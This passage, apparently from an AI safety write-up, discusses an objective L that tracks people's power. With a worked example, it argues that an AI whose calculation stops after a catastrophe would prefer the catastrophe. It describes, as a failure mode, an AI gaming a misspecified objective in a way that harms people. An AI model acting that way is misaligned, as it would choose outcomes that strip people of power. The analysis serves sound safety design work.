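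The AI must also keep counting a person's lost power at every step after a catastrophe, because each additional step lowers the total in the same way. Suppose one person would have 1 bit of power forever, the AI discounts the future by 1% per step, and the other parameters are 1. L is then about −5.6 bits. If the person instead fell to 0 bits immediately and the model ended the calculation there, L would be 0, so the AI would prefer the catastrophe.
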